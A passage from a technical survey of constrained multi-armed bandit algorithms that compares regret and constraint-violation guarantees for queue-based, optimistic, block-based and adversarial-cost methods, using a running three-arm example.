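A larger $V$ lowers the regret bound and raises the violation bound. Setting $V = \sqrt{T}$ gives regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ and violation of order $\sqrt{T}/\rho$. Setting $V = \rho\sqrt{T}$ instead gives regret of order $\sqrt{T}/\rho$ and violation of order $\sqrt{T}$.

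A learner with unknown means can use upper bounds for rewards and lower bounds for costs, which adds the usual sum of confidence widths. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta do this in OptDual-CMDP, which they designed to reduce computation. OptCMDP's linear program has a variable for every combination of state, action, next state and time step, or two million variables for 100 states, ten actions and 20 steps. OptDual-CMDP instead solves an ordinary unconstrained problem at the current price (the Lagrange multiplier). However, *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* bounds only its signed regret and signed violation. The paper's discussion suggests that this weakness comes from the method and not just the proof. The running example supports this, because OptDual-CMDP would play a single arm in each round. A related version, OptPrimalDual-CMDP, does randomise because it changes its probabilities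 gradually, but its guarantee is also only for signed totals.

### Spending less than the budget to remove the violation

Liu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *An Efficient Pessimistic-Optimistic Algorithm for Stochastic Linear Bandits with General Constraints*, add a small amount $\epsilon_t$ to the queue in every round:

$$Q_{t+1} = \max\{0,\ Q_t + C_t - \tau + \epsilon_t\}.$$

The learner now behaves as if its budget were $\tau - \epsilon_t$. With a single budget, the settings are

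$$\epsilon_t = \sqrt{\frac{6}{t}}, \qquad V_t = \rho\sqrt{\frac{2t}{3}} ,$$

where ρ, which they call Slater's constant, is an input to the algorithm. In the running example ρ can be 0.3, thanks to arm 1. The tightened budget is then 0.3 in round 600 and 0.39 in round 60,000. Before round 67 it is below the cost of every arm, so no policy could meet it.

The signed violation up to round *t* is at most the queue minus the sum of the $\epsilon$ terms. That sum grows as about $4.9\sqrt{t}$. The bound on the expected queue grows only as about $3.3\sqrt{t}$, plus a constant that depends on ρ. Eventually the sum overtakes the queue, at a time that doesn't depend on how long the run will last. For one budget, the theorem limits the violation up to round *t* to

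$$\max\Bigl\{0,\ \frac{48}{\rho}\log\frac{16}{\rho} + \frac{24}{\rho^2} + \frac{30}{\rho} + 8 - \sqrt{t}\Bigr\}.$$

With ρ = 0.3, this reaches zero after about 1.02 million rounds, and with ρ = 0.03 after about 1.4 billion. The waiting time doesn't depend on T, but it can still be longer than most real runs.

"Zero violation" here has a narrow meaning. The theorem concerns

$$\max\Bigl\{0,\ \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{s=1}^{t} (C_s - \tau)\Bigr]\Bigr\},$$

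so it takes the positive part only after adding up the rounds and averaging over all possible runs. This is a signed violation in the terms used earlier. When it is zero, the expected total cost so far is at most τ*t*, although single rounds may still exceed the budget and some runs may have spent too much overall. Liu and colleagues also bound the probability of overspending in a single run, after a sufficiently long start. That bound shrinks as $e^{-\rho\sqrt{t}/50}$, up to a constant. With ρ = 0.3 the exponential is 0.55 after 10,000 rounds and 0.0025 after a million.

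Liu and colleagues argue that their limit resembles a limit on each round's policy, because a policy's average cost approaches its mean once the process converges. The price method in the running example never converges in this sense, since it keeps switching between a policy that costs 0.3 and one that costs 0.8.

The theorem also assumes that the learner sees the current cost of every arm before choosing. This could be realistic for a dispatcher who can see how busy each server is, but not for a drug whose side effects appear later. If the costs are linear and the learner sees them only after acting, Liu and colleagues state that a variant reaches zero violation after a number of rounds of order $d^2\log^2 T/\rho^4$. This covers K separate arms, with *d* = K. Unlike in the theorem, the waiting time now depends on the horizon T, but it grows slowly, quadrupling when T rises from a million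 to a trillion.

In practice, violation may reach zero much sooner. Liu and colleagues simulated the assignment of hospital patients to wards, using real data and limits on capacity, fairness and nursing resources. In one run of 10,000 rounds, the three types of violation reached zero after 32, 50 and 54 rounds. They did not use the theorem's formula to choose the weight and tightening, so the run is stronger evidence for the method than for the formula.

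They also report much lower regret than OPB on Pacchiano and colleagues' four-armed problem, with a budget of 0.5. None of those arms has a mean cost above 0.5, so no policy could have exceeded the budget. The comparison therefore shows how much OPB's unnecessary caution adds to its regret, but not whether the queue can enforce a limit.

### Where the gap factor returns

Tightening works because it turns violation into regret. If a method would overspend by $B\sqrt{T}$ in total, lowering its budget by $B/\sqrt{T}$ per round saves the same amount. The cost in reward follows from mixing the best policy with the one that has margin ρ. If the learner plays the latter with probability ε/ρ, the mixture costs at most τ − ε, and its reward is lower than $r^*$ by

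$$\frac{\epsilon}{\rho}\,(r^* - r_s) \ \le\ \frac{\epsilon}{\rho} .$$

Over the whole run, removing a violation of order $\sqrt{T}$ can therefore add regret of order $\sqrt{T}/\rho$. This reintroduces the division by the gap $\rho$ that doubly optimistic learning had avoided. Liu and colleagues' regret bound also has a term divided by the gap, $4\sqrt{6T}/\rho$, along with a constant of $60/\rho^3$ and the usual regret from learning the rewards.

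When the learner plays only arms with the highest net value, the multiplier λ* is exactly the reward lost per unit of signed violation removed. By the identity for regret, removing 100 units of signed violation in the running example lowers total reward by 80 units. The multiplier can't exceed $(r^* - r_s)/\rho$, the same slope of 1.27 as in OPB's reward bonus.

When the lower-cost arm is only slightly below the budget, removing each unit of excess cost can sacrifice much more reward. With a budget of 0.4, suppose one arm has reward 0.2 and cost 0.397, and the other has reward 1 and cost 0.41. Each unit of cost removed lowers the reward by 0.8/0.013, or about 62, so removing the same 100 units lowers it by about 6,150. Users who can tolerate an average excess of 0.0001 per round over a million rounds, which adds up to 100, avoid this loss.

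Tightening can also make the doubly optimistic program safe, because adding two widths to every arm's lower cost bound gives the upper bound that OPB uses. The learner then needs the safe arm again, and the larger reward bonus to make up for the budget it leaves unspent. A small tightening doesn't make a price method safe, since it makes pulls of arm 3 rarer but each one still exceeds the budget by 0.4.

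Cayci, Zheng and Eryilmaz (2021), in *A Lyapunov-Based Methodology for Constrained Optimization with Bandit Feedback*, show the same conversion for separate arms whose costs the learner sees only after pulling. Their setting also has a total resource budget that ends the run, which equals the number of rounds if every pull uses one unit. Ignoring constants and learning terms, their algorithm, LyOn, has regret of order $T/V + \epsilon T$ and a signed violation of order $V - \epsilon T$, where ε is a fixed tightening. Choosing *V* of order $\sqrt{T\log T}$ and ε of order $\sqrt{\log T/T}$ makes the violation zero in sufficiently long runs and keeps the regret at order $\sqrt{KT\log T}$. The gap doesn't appear in that expression because Cayci and colleagues treat the margin as a constant.

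The table compares the guarantees for K separate arms and one budget. It leaves out constants, most logarithmic factors and regret terms that don't grow with T. *G* is the gap of the known safe arm, ρ is the Slater margin and *s* is the ratio $(r^* - r_s)/\rho$. The results for the two queue methods of Liu and colleagues and of Cayci and colleagues hold in expectation, while those for OPB and OptCMDP hold with high probability.

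| Method | Needs a safe arm | Regret | Positive violation | Signed violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPB | Yes | $\sqrt{KT}/G$ | 0 | At most 0 |
| Doubly optimistic program (OptCMDP) | No | $\sqrt{KT}$ | $\sqrt{KT}$ | At most $\sqrt{KT}$ |
| OptDual-CMDP | No, but uses *s* to set its step | $\sqrt{KT} + s\sqrt{T}$ | No guarantee | $(1 + 1/s)\sqrt{KT}$ |
| Liu and colleagues, costs seen before acting | No, but needs a value for ρ | $(K + 1/\rho)\sqrt{T}$ | No guarantee | 0 after a time that depends only on ρ |
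| Liu and colleagues, costs seen after acting | No, but needs a value for ρ | $K\sqrt{T}/\rho$ | No guarantee | 0 after about $K^2\log^2 T/\rho^4$ rounds |
| Cayci and colleagues | No, but needs a lower bound on ρ | $\sqrt{KT\log T}$, with ρ held constant | No guarantee | 0 at the end of a long enough run |

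## When regret can grow only logarithmically

In an ordinary bandit problem, regret can grow as slowly as log T if every other arm is worse than the best one by a fixed gap. Researchers call this logarithmic bound instance-dependent because it depends on the gaps in the particular problem.

The running example also has a fixed gap, since the best policy earns 0.58 and the other three candidates earn at most 0.50. Whether this gap is enough for regret of order log T depends on what the learner knows about the costs and how strictly the budget applies.

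### When the learner knows the costs

Suppose the learner knows all three costs but none of the rewards, as in the 2015 paper by Burnetas and colleagues. The regret identity then implies that the learner can lose reward only by playing arm 1, which loses 0.14 each time, or by leaving budget unspent.

It can't avoid arm 1 altogether. The line through arms 2 and 3 has a height of 0.34 at arm 1's cost, so arm 1 would belong in the best policy if its mean reward were above 0.34. The learner has to pull it often enough to rule this out. Let $I_a$ be the smallest relative entropy between arm *a*'s reward distribution and one that would bring the arm into the best policy. Burnetas and colleagues show that in a long run the learner must pull such an arm at least about $\log T / I_a$ times. The expected regret therefore satisfies

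$$\liminf_{T\to\infty} \frac{R(T)}{\log T} \ \ge\ \sum_{a} \frac{\varphi_a}{I_a} ,$$

where $\varphi_a$ is the reduced cost and the sum covers the arms outside the best policy that a higher reward could bring into it.

The logarithm comes from the alternative problem, in which arm 1 earns slightly more than 0.34. Neglecting arm 1 there loses reward in nearly every round, so a good learner can do so with probability only about 1/T. The change of measure that gave the lower bound for the safety gap then implies that the learner needs about log T of evidence before it can neglect arm 1 in the original problem.

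If rewards are 0 or 1, $I_1$ is about 0.048, so the learner needs about 21 log T pulls of arm 1. That is 193 pulls and a loss of 27 over 10,000 rounds, or 289 pulls and a loss of 40 over a million rounds. Some arms need no such exploration. For example, a fourth arm with a cost of 0.95 would need a mean reward above 1.02 to enter the best policy, which is impossible when rewards are at most 1.

The bound applies to learners whose regret grows more slowly than any positive power of T on every problem. This condition excludes a learner that always plays arms 2 and 3 in the right proportions, which has no regret here but does badly on other problems.

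### Playing in blocks

To match the lower bound, the learner must also use almost all of its budget. The policy of Burnetas and colleagues does this by pulling arms in blocks. For arms 2 and 3, the block is four pulls of arm 2 followed by one of arm 3. For arms 1 and 3, it is four pulls of arm 1 followed by three of arm 3.

The learner begins with a block that includes every arm. In the running example, one pull of each arm is enough because the three costs total 1.2, an average of 0.4 per round. At the start of each later block, the learner takes the following steps.

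1. It looks at the candidates (single arms within the budget and pairs around it) that it has already played in at least a fixed share of the blocks, and picks the one with the highest estimated reward.
2. It raises the average reward of each arm as far as the data plausibly allow, and checks whether any arm outside the chosen candidate could now improve on it.
3. If so, it plays the most promising candidate containing such an arm. Otherwise it plays the candidate from step 1.

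For normal rewards with a known standard deviation σ, the raised average after *n* pulls and *S* rounds is the ordinary average plus $\sigma\sqrt{2\log S / n}$. This has the same form as the usual upper confidence bound.

Under three technical conditions, this policy's regret divided by log T converges to the lower bound, so even the constant is the best possible. Burnetas and colleagues verify the conditions for normal rewards with known variances. The unspent budget grows more slowly than log T. Like the earlier fixed schedule of blocks, the policy keeps the average cost so far within the budget at every round but doesn't meet a per-round budget.

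When the learner knows the costs, though, a per-round budget doesn't prevent logarithmic regret either, even if the optimum is mixed. The learner can replace each block with a random draw in the same proportions. Suppose it picks the candidate with the highest optimistic reward in each round. A wrong candidate earns at least 0.08 less than the best one, so the learner picks it only while at least one of that candidate's arms has a confidence width of 0.04 or more. Each time the learner does so, it has at least a 3/7 chance of pulling that arm. It therefore picks a wrong candidate in only about log T rounds, up to a constant factor. The best candidate spends exactly 0.4 in expectation in every round.

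*Optimal Data Driven Resource Allocation under Multi-Armed Bandit Observations* (Burnetas, Kanavetas and Katehakis, 2018) extends the block method to several resources. Each resource arrives at a constant rate, the learner can save what it doesn't use, and total use up to any round can't exceed what has arrived by then. An arm that needs a lot of one resource may force the learner to wait before pulling it again, so the learner can't do all its exploring at the start.

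The regret identity now has one price for each resource. If the best policy is unique and mixes *j* arms, exactly *j* − 1 resources have a positive price, and leaving some of the others unused adds no regret. The 2018 paper again gives a logarithmic lower bound and a policy that matches its constant. Burnetas and colleagues describe the new policy as simpler to compute than the earlier one, and they derive it for normal rewards with unknown variances and for rewards with finitely many possible values.

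### When the learner has to estimate the costs

With unknown costs, the learner can still identify the right arms quickly, but it no longer knows the exact proportions in which to play them. After *t* rounds of roughly correct play, the confidence widths for the costs of arms 2 and 3 are proportional to $1/\sqrt t$. Under a hard constraint, the learner must leave a similar amount of the budget unspent, and summing $1/\sqrt t$ over T rounds gives about $2\sqrt T$. OPB, the optimistic-pessimistic algorithm, would lose about 13,000 in reward over a million rounds by leaving budget unspent, even if all the averages were exactly right.

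A better algorithm could use a smaller margin, but it couldn't avoid regret growth of order $\sqrt T$. The following derivation for the running example is not taken from a published theorem. It compares the example with a second case in which arm 3 costs 0.8 + ε, where $\varepsilon = 1/\sqrt T$. As before, observed costs are normal with variance 1, and every policy must be feasible in at least 95 per cent of runs.

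1. In the second case, a feasible mixture of arms 2 and 3 can give arm 3 a probability of at most 0.1/(0.5 + ε), which is slightly less than 0.2. The learner must respect this limit in every round.
2. One pull of arm 3 provides evidence of ε²/2, so T pulls provide at most 1/2. By Pinsker's inequality, the learner must then respect the same limit in at least 45 per cent of runs of the original example.
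3. In the original example, the limit leaves budget unspent and loses at least 0.08ε/(0.5 + ε) per round. The learner could make room for more of arm 3 by also playing arm 1, but this would lose more reward than it gained.

The pseudo-regret is therefore at least about $0.16\sqrt T$ in at least 45 per cent of runs. If costs are 0 or 1, each pull provides about six times as much evidence, which reduces the bound to about $0.064\sqrt T$, but it still grows as $\sqrt T$. The table compares the $0.16\sqrt T$ bound with the loss that the known-cost bound requires.

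| Rounds | Loss from exploring arm 1, with known costs | Loss from unspent budget, with unknown costs |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 27 | 16 |
| 1,000,000 | 40 | 160 |
| 100,000,000 | 54 | 1,600 |

The earlier minimax bounds show only that some hard problem exists for each algorithm. This bound holds for the running example itself, because a learner guaranteed to be safe on every problem has to allow for the second case even when it isn't the true one. Larger gaps between the arms wouldn't remove the $\sqrt T$ either, because they don't help the learner find the exact proportions.

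### When there is budget to spare

With a budget of 0.9, however, arm 3 alone is the best policy. It leaves 0.1 unspent, so the budget's shadow price is zero.

In a run of a million rounds, if arm 3's observed average cost stays at its true mean, the learner must pull arm 3 about 3,860 times before the upper bound on its cost falls to 0.9. The number of pulls needed grows only as log T. From then on the learner can play arm 3 alone, and it loses reward only when it tries arm 1 or arm 2, whose gaps are now 0.7 and 0.4. Regret of order log T is therefore possible under a hard constraint.

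The constant depends heavily on the amount of spare budget. With a budget of 0.81, the learner would need about 386,000 pulls of arm 3, so regret would grow much like $\sqrt T$ for a large part of a million-round run. If arm 3 cost exactly the budget, the two-arm argument used for the safety gap would again give $\sqrt T$ regret.

### Logarithmic regret in exchange for violation

Under a soft constraint, a learner can choose whether the $\sqrt T$ appears in its regret or in its violation. *Multi-Armed Bandits with Minimum Aggregated Revenue Constraints* (Ben Yahmed, El Ferchichi et al., 2025) studies this choice for a platform that recommends films from several providers. Each user picks a category, such as action or comedy, and the platform then picks a provider. The goal is to maximise total reward, but every provider must earn a minimum average amount across all categories.

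Let $p_c$ be the known probability of category *c*, $\mu_{k,c}$ the unknown mean reward of provider *k* in that category, $w_{k,c}$ the probability of choosing the provider there, and $b_k$ the provider's minimum. The best policy solves

$$\max_{w}\ \sum_{c}\sum_k p_c\, w_{k,c}\, \mu_{k,c} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_c p_c\, w_{k,c}\, \mu_{k,c} \ge b_k \ \text{ for every } k ,$$

where the probabilities in each category add up to 1. The unknown rewards appear in both the objective and the constraints, whereas the running example has a separate unknown cost for each arm.

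Ben Yahmed and colleagues solve this program in every round with confidence bounds in place of the means. Their algorithm OLP uses upper bounds throughout. OPLP uses upper bounds in the objective and lower bounds in the constraints, but if no policy satisfies the constraints under the lower bounds, it uses upper bounds for both. OPLP therefore doesn't need an initial safe policy, but it can miss the minimums early in the run. The guarantees, omitting problem-dependent constants, are as follows.

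| Algorithm | Expected regret | Expected violation |
|---|---|---|
| OLP | $\log^2 T$ | $\log^2 T + \sqrt{T\log T}$ |
| OPLP | $\log^2 T + \sqrt{T\log T}$ | $\log^2 T$ |

Both are positive totals, so a good round can't make up for a bad one. The square-root terms disappear if the best policy gives every provider more than its minimum, as in the running example with a budget of 0.9.

For every wrong guess about which constraints hold with equality and which providers the best policy leaves out of each category, the proof defines a gap that measures how infeasible or unrewarding the guess is. Once the algorithm has identified both correctly, only the proportions can be wrong. OLP overestimates what the constrained providers earn, so it shows them slightly too rarely. The platform then earns more than the best feasible policy would, and its regret in that round is zero. Doubly optimistic play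 does the same in the running example when it gives arm 3 a probability of 0.37 instead of 0.20. OPLP shows the constrained providers slightly too often, so its long-run error is lost reward. Its bounds also grow when even the safest policy barely meets all the minimums.

Ben Yahmed and colleagues also prove a lower bound for the sum of regret and violation, using a problem with three providers and three categories. One provider can earn only in the second category. If the platform always chose it there, it would earn 0.50 per round, averaged over all users. Its minimum is 0.25, so the platform should choose it there half the time. Another provider would earn twice as much in that category, so choosing the constrained provider more often than necessary loses reward. If the constrained provider's true figure were 0.49 instead of 0.50, choosing it half the time would leave it 0.005 short in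 every round.

They show that, for any run of at least 16 rounds, every algorithm has a combined regret and violation of at least order $\sqrt T$ on some problem that differs from this one only slightly, and only in that mean. A platform that never missed a minimum would therefore have regret of at least that order on such a problem. This supports the margin argument, although the setting is different and this regret may occur on a neighbouring problem rather than the original.

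The same work shows that on the original three-provider problem, any algorithm that learns well on all problems has regret of at least order log T. With a single category, according to Ben Yahmed and colleagues, Baudry and others (2024) achieved regret that doesn't grow, with violation of order $\sqrt T$. In that case every provider needs some revenue, so the best policy keeps playing every arm and the learner gets its data without extra exploration. With several categories, the best policy leaves some providers out of some categories, and the learner has to explore those combinations, which adds to its regret. In the running example, the learner has to explore arm 1 for the same reason, unless it already knows that arm's reward.

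### A logarithmic bound for only some of the arms

Some published logarithmic bounds are easy to misread. *Thompson Sampling for Linearly Constrained Bandits* (Saxena, Gonzalez and Jaldén, 2020) considers arms with known payoffs and unknown success probabilities, where the average success rate must be at least η. One application is a wireless transmitter. A faster rate carries more data per packet but loses more packets, and a video call can tolerate only a limited share of lost packets.

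Their algorithm, LinConTS, applies Thompson sampling to the success probabilities, solves the linear program with the sampled values, and draws an arm from the solution. If the program has no solution, it picks an arm uniformly at random. The abstract gives a bound of order $\log T$ on regret and violation "for the suboptimal arms", those the best policy never plays. The theorems add a term of order $\sqrt T$ to both totals for the arms that the best policy does play. An earlier version of the paper claimed $\log T$ for these arms too, but a footnote now withdraws that claim because the work it relied on gives only a $\sqrt T$ bound.

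The square-root term in the regret bound can be much larger than the logarithmic term. Suppose a fast rate has payoff 1 and succeeds half the time, while a slow rate has payoff 0.5 and succeeds 90 per cent of the time. If η is 0.7, the best policy uses each half the time and earns 0.475. A medium rate with payoff 0.8 would have to succeed more than 60.8 per cent of the time to be part of the best policy. If it succeeds only half the time, the logarithmic term over a million rounds is between 43 and 173, depending on a free parameter in the proof, while the square-root term is about 1,590.

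Both totals in these theorems are signed sums over the run, so negative values in some rounds can offset positive values in others. LinConTS also wouldn't meet a hard constraint, because its random draws can be too favourable, like the random cost draws discussed earlier.

### Budgets for the whole run

In the knapsack model, logarithmic regret is easier to achieve because a learner can correct its proportions later by watching how much of the supply is left. Sankararaman and Slivkins obtain it when only one resource besides time is limited and the best policy uses a single arm, possibly skipping some rounds. They measure regret against the best fixed distribution over arms, and their bound is of order $(K/g)\log T$, where $g$ is the smallest reduced cost of any other arm. If the best arm's cost is too close to the average budget per round, the bound has $g^2$ in place of $g$.

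In the running example, a budget of 0.9 per round meets the conditions because arm 3 alone is best. A budget of 0.05 also meets them if the learner may skip rounds. The best policy then plays arm 1 half the time and skips the other half, but the learner doesn't need to find these proportions because it can play arm 1 until the supply runs out. The conditions fail at a budget of 0.4 because the best policy mixes arms 2 and 3.

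When the optimal policy is randomised, Sankararaman and Slivkins instead bound the number of rounds with low reward. If the supply is proportional to T, the policy falls short of the best average reward by at least ε in at most about $K\log T/\varepsilon^2$ rounds. If each round is a different user, most users therefore get close to the best average reward.

In *Non-monotonic Resource Utilization in the Bandits with Knapsacks Problem*, Kumar and Kleinberg (2022) obtain logarithmic regret with a mixed optimum. In their model, an arm can add to a resource as well as use it up. Suppose the learner in the running example receives 0.4 units in every round and uses some of its supply to pull an arm. On average, its reserve grows by 0.1 in a round when it pulls arm 2 and shrinks by 0.4 when it pulls arm 3. A learner that knows the distributions follows a simple rule in round *t*.

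- If the reserve is below 1, it skips the round.
- If the reserve is at least 1 but below $c\log(T - t)$, for some constant *c*, it plays arm 2.
- Otherwise, it plays arm 3.

The reserve protects the learner against running out, and the target falls towards the end so that little remains unused. The expected amount left over, the expected number of skipped rounds and the regret all stay below constants that don't depend on T. The learner doesn't need to know the exact costs, only that arm 2 adds to the reserve and arm 3 reduces it, because the level of the reserve determines when to switch. A learner with a per-round budget has no reserve to use in this way.

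If the learner doesn't know the distributions, it first plays all the arms in turn until it has identified which resources limit the best policy and which arms that policy uses. It then gathers more data on those arms before it starts to steer the reserve. These two phases take a number of rounds proportional to log T, so the total regret is also of order log T.

This result requires several quantities to stay above fixed positive values. In particular, every arm must, on average, either increase or decrease each resource. With one resource and an arm that leaves it unchanged on average, even the best possible policy can have regret of order $\sqrt T$ compared with the linear program.

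The constants are also very large. The proof takes *c* to be at least 6 divided by the square of the smallest average change in the reserve, which gives 600 here. In a run of a million rounds, a learner that already knew the distributions would play arm 2 for roughly the first 83,000 rounds to build up a reserve of about 8,300. It would finish with about 3,800 units unspent, which could have earned about 3,000 in reward. Drawing from the 0.8–0.2 mixture throughout, with the full supply available from the start, would lose only about 280 in reward. That loss grows as $\sqrt T$, so it would exceed 3,000 only after more than 100 million rounds. For a learner that has to estimate the means, the bound on the identification phase allows more than four million pulls per arm, which exceeds the number of rounds in the run.

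Sankararaman and Slivkins claim a lower bound that seems to conflict with this result. They state that when the best policy is far from using a single arm, every algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt T$ on one of two problems very close to the original. Kumar and Kleinberg use a benchmark at least as demanding. Their result also applies to the ordinary knapsack model if every arm's expected cost differs from the average budget by a fixed amount.

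It is hard to tell which problems the lower bound covers. Its printed conditions include a positive gap for every arm but one, yet two arms that share the best mixture both have a gap of zero. Sankararaman and Slivkins also argue that the earlier logarithmic bound by Li and colleagues, which uses similar separation conditions, is at least $\sqrt T$ wherever their own lower bound applies. The stated conditions don't make clear whether the same is true of the later result.

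## When rewards or costs change over time

The guarantees so far assume that every arm has a fixed mean reward and a fixed mean cost. In practice, customers may tire of a type of notification, and side effects may become more common as the mix of patients changes. The most cautious model lets an adversary choose a mean reward $r_t(a)$ and a mean cost $c_t(a)$ for every arm *a* and round *t*, usually before the run begins. This model is useful even when there is no real adversary, because a guarantee that holds for the worst sequence of means holds for every sequence.

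### Changing rewards with fixed costs

When the rewards are adversarial but the costs are not, the same policies are feasible in every round. The benchmark is the feasible policy with the highest total reward over the run, which the learner could identify only in hindsight.

The upper-confidence-bound rule no longer works, because an arm's past average may be a poor predictor of its next reward. The learner instead gradually shifts probability towards arms that have done well. Since it sees only the reward of the arm it pulls, it divides that reward by the probability of pulling that arm. If arm 3 has probability 0.2 and gives a reward of 0.9, the learner records 4.5 for it. When the learner pulls another arm, it records zero for arm 3, so the recorded values for arm 3 average 0.9.

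A hard constraint can still be met when only the rewards change, because OPB's safety proof does not use them. *Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs* (Genalti et al., 2025) gives an algorithm that keeps every round's policy within budget with high probability. Its regret bound has one term for the difficulty of meeting the constraints and another for learning the rewards, and the bound can be much smaller than $\sqrt T$ when the rewards are favourable. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (Sridharan and Yoo, 2024) obtains regret of order $\sqrt T$ for linear constraints, also with safety in every round. In both papers, the unknown costs stay fixed.

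### Two benchmarks for changing costs

When costs change, a fixed policy π may be within budget in some rounds and over it in others. The benchmark can be the best policy that meets the budget on average,

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_a \pi(a)\,c_t(a) \le \tau ,$$

or the best one that meets it in every round,

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,c_t(a) \le \tau \quad\text{for every } t .$$

Any policy that meets the budget in every round also meets it on average. The best policy that meets the budget on average therefore earns at least as much reward as the best one that meets it in every round, so the average benchmark is harder to match.

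### Why no learner can match the average benchmark

*Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints* (Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu, 2009) proves that a learner can't in general match the average benchmark while keeping its own average cost within the budget. The proof uses a game with two options and costs measured relative to the budget. In each round, the opponent chooses whether to be lenient or harsh.

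| Opponent | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | reward 1, cost −1 | reward 0, cost −1 |
| Harsh | reward 1, cost +1 | reward −1, cost −1 |

If the opponent is harsh in half of the rounds, always playing option 1 meets the budget on average and earns 1 per round. The opponent watches the learner and repeats two steps.

1. It is harsh until option 1 makes up at most three quarters of the learner's choices so far.
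2. It is then lenient for the same number of rounds.

If the learner never lets the share of option 1 fall that low, the opponent stays harsh and the learner's average cost ends up at least 0.5 over the budget. Otherwise, whenever step 2 ends, the opponent has been harsh in exactly half of the rounds, so the benchmark earns 1 per round. By then the learner has played option 2, which never earns anything, in at least an eighth of the rounds, so the learner's average reward is at most 7/8. This gap of at least 1/8 recurs however long the game lasts.

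That opponent reacts to the learner, and the game has no fixed end. *No-Regret is not enough! Bandits with General Constraints through Adaptive Regret Minimization* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and Celli, 2024) gives a simpler construction that has two phases and fixes every reward and cost in advance. The version below adapts it to arms 1 and 3 of the running example, with a budget of 0.4 and 10,000 rounds.

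| Rounds | Arm 1 | Arm 3 |
|---|---|---|
| First 5,000, both cases | reward 0.2, cost 0.1 | reward 0.9, cost 0.8 |
| Last 5,000, case A | reward 0.2, cost 0.1 | reward 0.2, cost 0 |
| Last 5,000, case B | reward 0.2, cost 0.4 | reward 0.2, cost 0.4 |

The cases are identical for the first 5,000 rounds, so the learner must behave the same way in both. Let *p* be the average probability it assigns to arm 3 over those rounds.

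1. In case A, always playing arm 3 costs 0.4 on average and is the best policy. The learner's regret is 5,000 × 0.7 × (1 − *p*), or 3,500 − 3,500*p*.
2. In case B, the learner spends exactly the budget in the second half whatever it does, so it can't make up for earlier excesses. Its signed violation is 5,000 × (0.7*p* − 0.3), or 3,500*p* − 1,500.
3. The two add up to 2,000 for every *p*.

With T rounds the sum is 0.2T, so regret and violation can't both grow more slowly than T. The same argument holds even for a learner that sees the rewards and costs of both arms in every round, because it still can't see future rounds. In case A, the benchmark overspends by 0.4 per round in the first half and relies on later savings that the learner can't yet know about.

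For a single budget, Mannor and colleagues also identify the highest target that a learner can always reach. If the benchmark's reward is plotted against the share of harsh rounds, the target is the highest convex curve that is nowhere above that plot. In their game, this is a straight line from 1, when the opponent is never harsh, to 0, when it always is. If half of the rounds are harsh, the learner can guarantee only 0.5 per round, although the benchmark earns 1.

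### Requiring the benchmark to be feasible in every round

A learner can avoid the impossibility by using the weaker benchmark, a policy that meets the budget in every round. In case A, such a policy can give arm 3 a probability of at most 3/7. This benchmark earns 3,500 over the run, which a learner can match, while the average benchmark earns 5,500. According to *Dynamic Regret Bounds for Online Omniprediction with Long Term Constraints* (2025), research after 2009 turned to the weaker benchmark in response to the impossibility result. In *Cautious regret minimization*, Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues (2019) define an intermediate benchmark that must meet the budget over windows of a given length. A window of one round gives the every-round benchmark, and a window of T rounds gives the average one.

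The benchmark may also change as the costs change. *Bandits in Flux* (Si Salem, 2026) compares the learner with the best sequence of policies that are each feasible in their own round. No learner can keep up with arbitrary changes, so the bound depends on the path length *P*, the total change in the benchmark's probabilities from round to round. If the learner knows *P* in advance, its regret is of order $\sqrt{PT}$ and its signed violation of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors. The method is price-based and assumes that some fixed policy stays strictly below the budget in every round.

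This works well for slow drift. If the cost of arm 3 rises steadily from 0.7 to 0.9 over the run and nothing else in the running example changes, the best probability of playing arm 3 falls from 0.25 to 0.17. *P* is then only about 0.17, so the drift adds little to the usual $\sqrt T$.

Si Salem also gives a bound of order $V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, where *V* is the total change in rewards. This bound seems to fail when costs change, because *V* doesn't include them. Suppose the rewards of arms 1 and 3 are fixed, so *V* is zero, and arm 3's mean cost in each round is 0.4 or 1 with equal probability. The benchmark knows the mean cost in each round. It plays arm 3 with probability 1 when that cost is 0.4 and 1/3 when it is 1, and earns 0.667 on average. A learner that can't predict the cost can play arm 3 at most half the time if it is to keep its own average cost at 0.4. It then earns 0.55 on average,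 which is 0.117 per round less than the benchmark for the whole run.

### Guaranteeing a fraction of the best reward

Another option is to keep a demanding benchmark but aim for only part of its reward. Bernasconi and colleagues compare their learner with the best fixed action, ignoring the budget altogether. They scale costs so that no action exceeds the budget by more than 1, and assume that some policy is at least ρ below it in every round. Their algorithm then earns at least

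$$\frac{\rho}{1+\rho}$$

of the benchmark's reward, less a term of order $\sqrt T$, with a signed violation of order $\sqrt T$. The learner doesn't need to know ρ.

The fraction comes from mixing the benchmark with an arm that costs less than the budget. In the running example, costs can exceed the budget by at most 0.6, and arm 1 is 0.3 below it. If arm 1's cost stays the same, a policy can play the benchmark with probability 0.3/(0.3 + 0.6) = 1/3, the same limit as for an untried arm, and arm 1 otherwise. This policy stays within budget however the other costs change, and earns at least a third of the benchmark's reward.

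The method is price-based and needs low regret over every stretch of rounds. A learner with low regret only over the whole run could do well early, overspend throughout the last third, and still appear to have no regret. Bernasconi and colleagues also use their two-phase construction to show that no algorithm whose violation grows more slowly than T can guarantee a larger fraction. (The printed theorem has its inequality the wrong way round, but the text and proof make the intended direction clear.) *Beyond Primal-Dual Methods in Bandits with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2024) and *Online Resource Allocation With General Constraints* (2026) use the same fraction as their target.

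### Letting the bound grow with the amount of change

A guaranteed third of the reward is a poor result if costs have hardly changed. Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues (2026), in *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs*, make this objection and instead prove bounds that worsen gradually as costs change more. They measure the change by the total distance between the actual mean costs and the closest fixed list of costs:

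$$C = \min_{g}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{a=1}^{K} \lvert c_t(a) - g(a)\rvert .$$

With several budgets, *C* is the largest of these totals. Rewards may change arbitrarily without affecting *C*. If arm 3 costs 0.8 except in 100 rounds, when it costs 0.2, then *C* is 60. In case A above, *C* is 4,000, or 0.4T, so the bounds don't contradict the impossibility result.

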